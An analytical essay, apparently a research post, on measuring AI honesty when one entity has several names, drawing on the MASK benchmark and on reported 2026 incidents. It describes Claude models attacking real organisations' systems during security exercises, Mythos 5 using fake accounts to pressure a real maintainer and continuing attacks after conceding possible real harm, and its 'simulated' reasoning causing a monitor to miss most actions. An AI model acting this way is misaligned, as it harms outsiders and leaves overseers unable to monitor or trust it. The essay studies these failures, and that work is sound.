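A model that does know that Jack Back is David Guetta can mislead people with a true answer. A fan asks the festival's chatbot whether Guetta is playing tonight, which the organisers want to keep secret. The chatbot answers, "Tonight's only act is Jack Back." A judge that knows the alias converts this to "Guetta is playing", which matches the model's belief, so the answer counts as honest. The fan concludes that Guetta isn't playing and goes home. If the judge didn't know the alias, it would probably treat the answer as evasive, and the honesty score would be just as high.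 Ren and colleagues deliberately measure only explicit falsehoods, not deception by withholding information.

These errors are probably uncommon in MASK. It used a model to derive each proposition from its pressure prompt, and then the neutral questions from the proposition, so the same name will usually appear in all three. The risk is greater when somebody applies the same logic to long documents or to records of an AI agent's work, where one company may appear as a brand name, a web domain and an IP address.

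### Reducing the error

An evaluator can make several changes, but each has a cost.

| Change | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the neutral questions under every name that the pressured answer might use | Shows whether the model has a belief under the name it used | Takes more queries and loses examples about obscure subjects |
| Ask separately whether the names belong to one thing | Helps tell a lie from a missing identity | Models can answer such questions unreliably, or confirm an identity that they don't use |
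| State the identity in both prompts | Makes a missing identity unlikely | Tests a belief that the evaluator has just supplied |
| Accept aliases when grading | Stops "NYC" and "New York City" from counting as a contradiction | Creates the errors above if the model doesn't connect the names |
| Ask readers who don't know the identity what they would conclude | Catches true answers that mislead | Adds another judgement, on which readers may differ |

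The loss of examples in the first row could be large. If a model gives the right answer under each of three names 90 per cent of the time, and the answers are independent, it is right under all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time. Evaluators could avoid most of this loss by requiring a consistent belief only under the name the model used in its pressured answer.

Accepting aliases is safe for measuring accuracy, where only the facts matter. For honesty, it seems better to accept only aliases that the tested model knows refer to the same person, even though this means grading each model differently. A dishonest model could exploit this rule by pretending not to know an alias. Evaluators should also look for signs that it treats the two names as belonging to the same person elsewhere, such as putting Guetta's songs on a Jack Back playlist.

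### Did the models know that their targets were real?

In 2026, investigators had to use records of real incidents to judge what models believed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises had fictional targets. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

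In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The July account relied on the models' written reasoning. For the September account, the investigators also questioned the models at different points in the record, changed the evidence and let the models continue, and used interpretability tools to read their activations. They studied three of the incidents in depth.

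Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. The investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement about only 1 per cent or so. Anthropic attributes the difference to biased reasoning. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, since the original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the copies saw the evidence without that context. But the prompt can hardly justify treating signs of a real internet as proof of an elaborate simulation, as the model often did.

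When asked directly, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88 per cent of its answers soon after it committed to its plan, but later in close to zero. Acknowledgements rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays. Strong signs of a real internet raised that share to about 88 per cent but hardly changed what the model did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by the original route, and in 22 per cent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

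An unnamed research model, by contrast, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the investigators replayed this moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, and never did so if they replaced the name with a fictional one. The systems were the same before and after the model noticed the name, but it first represented them as other contestants' targets and then as a real company's property. This is about as close as the incidents come to a test of co-referring descriptions, though the 5.5 per cent rate makes it a weak test.

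### One name for two companies

Claude Opus 4.7 made nearly the opposite error to Lois Lane's by taking two companies with almost identical names, one fictional and one real, for the same target, or at least for parts of the same exercise. It wrote that the website was real. In 89 per cent of its answers to the investigators, it said that the company was real, and in 75 per cent it claimed to have authorisation.

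Replays support the idea that it acted on this belief. With the record unchanged, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site in about 69 per cent of runs. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made little difference (67 per cent), as one would expect if the model already took the company to be real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator to zero.

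Mythos 5 also seems to have relied on shared names in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the model searched for names from its fictional exercise. It found a project whose name contained a keyword from the test, and a developer whose email address shared a term with the exercise's records. From these coincidences it concluded that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise. It then tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

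In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, UK AISI's first technical paper called it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. For the fuller investigation in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model resume with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

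After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

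This resembles MASK, with an action in place of the pressured statement. A direct question elicits an apparent belief, and the task shows what the model does when it has another goal. However, the question also supplies a description of the maintainer. A model asked whether an attack would harm a real person has to consider him as a real person, while a model working on its task may represent him only as someone whose approval it needs. The wording also mattered, since Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models when they asked simply whether the maintainer was real. The answers show that the models could reach the right judgement, but not that this judgement was active while they attacked.

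### Mistake, recklessness or dishonesty

"The model knew that it was attacking a real company" can be true de re even if the model was sure that everything around it was simulated. This reading requires only that the model knowingly attacked certain systems and that those systems belonged to a real company. It is easy to satisfy because the models had long and detailed contact with their targets, and it settles little about blame. The de dicto reading requires that the model represented its target as a real company. Opus 4.7 did, but it's much less clear that Mythos 5 did in its original run.

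For Opus 4.7, the more important description is "a company that had nothing to do with the exercise". It knew de re that it was attacking such a company, but apparently not de dicto, because it took the company to be part of the exercise. Calling its conduct a mistake is therefore fair, though incomplete.

A mistake can also be reckless, which requires awareness of a serious risk of harming an outsider but not knowledge that one is doing so. That awareness has to be de dicto, because knowing about a system that happens to belong to an outsider doesn't alert one to the risk. When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 what its target was, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent to its being a real company unrelated to the exercise, but it almost never checked. Anthropic calls this reckless, which seems right if those answers reflect the probabilities the model was acting on.

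The case against Mythos 5 is stronger than the case against Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it acknowledged that the target might be real, and stopped attacking by the original route when the evidence left no doubt that it was. It behaved as though it could continue as long as there was any chance of a simulation. Changing the evidence about authorisation changed what Opus 4.7 did, so its false belief explains a good deal of its conduct, but Mythos 5's stated belief explains much less of what it did.

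Whether a model was dishonest depends on whom it thought it might be deceiving. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5 had created the accounts, so it had every reason to know that they didn't belong to independent people, and it used them to make the maintainer think they did. Those falsehoods were deliberate even if the model misjudged who the maintainer was. But if it was certain that he was a character in an exercise, its behavior was closer to bluffing in a game. MASK leaves out obviously fictional scenarios for a similar reason. To say that the model meant to deceive a real person, we need the de dicto claim that it believed the maintainer was a real person.

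It is harder to show that Mythos 5 lied to its overseers when it wrote that everything was simulated. Anthropic infers from contradictions between the model's successive answers that at least one wasn't an honest report of its beliefs. This doesn't follow, because a model's active belief can change between answers. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when the investigators asked why it was continuing. The model could have believed each number when it gave it, although the change looks like rationalising.

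Evidence from the activations is suggestive at best. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them, a tool that translates activations into English indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. On present evidence, the model's reasoning is better described as biased than dishonest.

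The investigators' replays can't fully settle what the models believed in the original incidents. A model that writes "this is a simulation" is right in a replay with simulated tools, but the same internal state could be mistaken on the real internet, as with the diamond and a perfect fake.

The model's reasoning, sincere or not, would also have misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The reasoning described the targets as simulated, and the monitor had evaluated the actions under that description.
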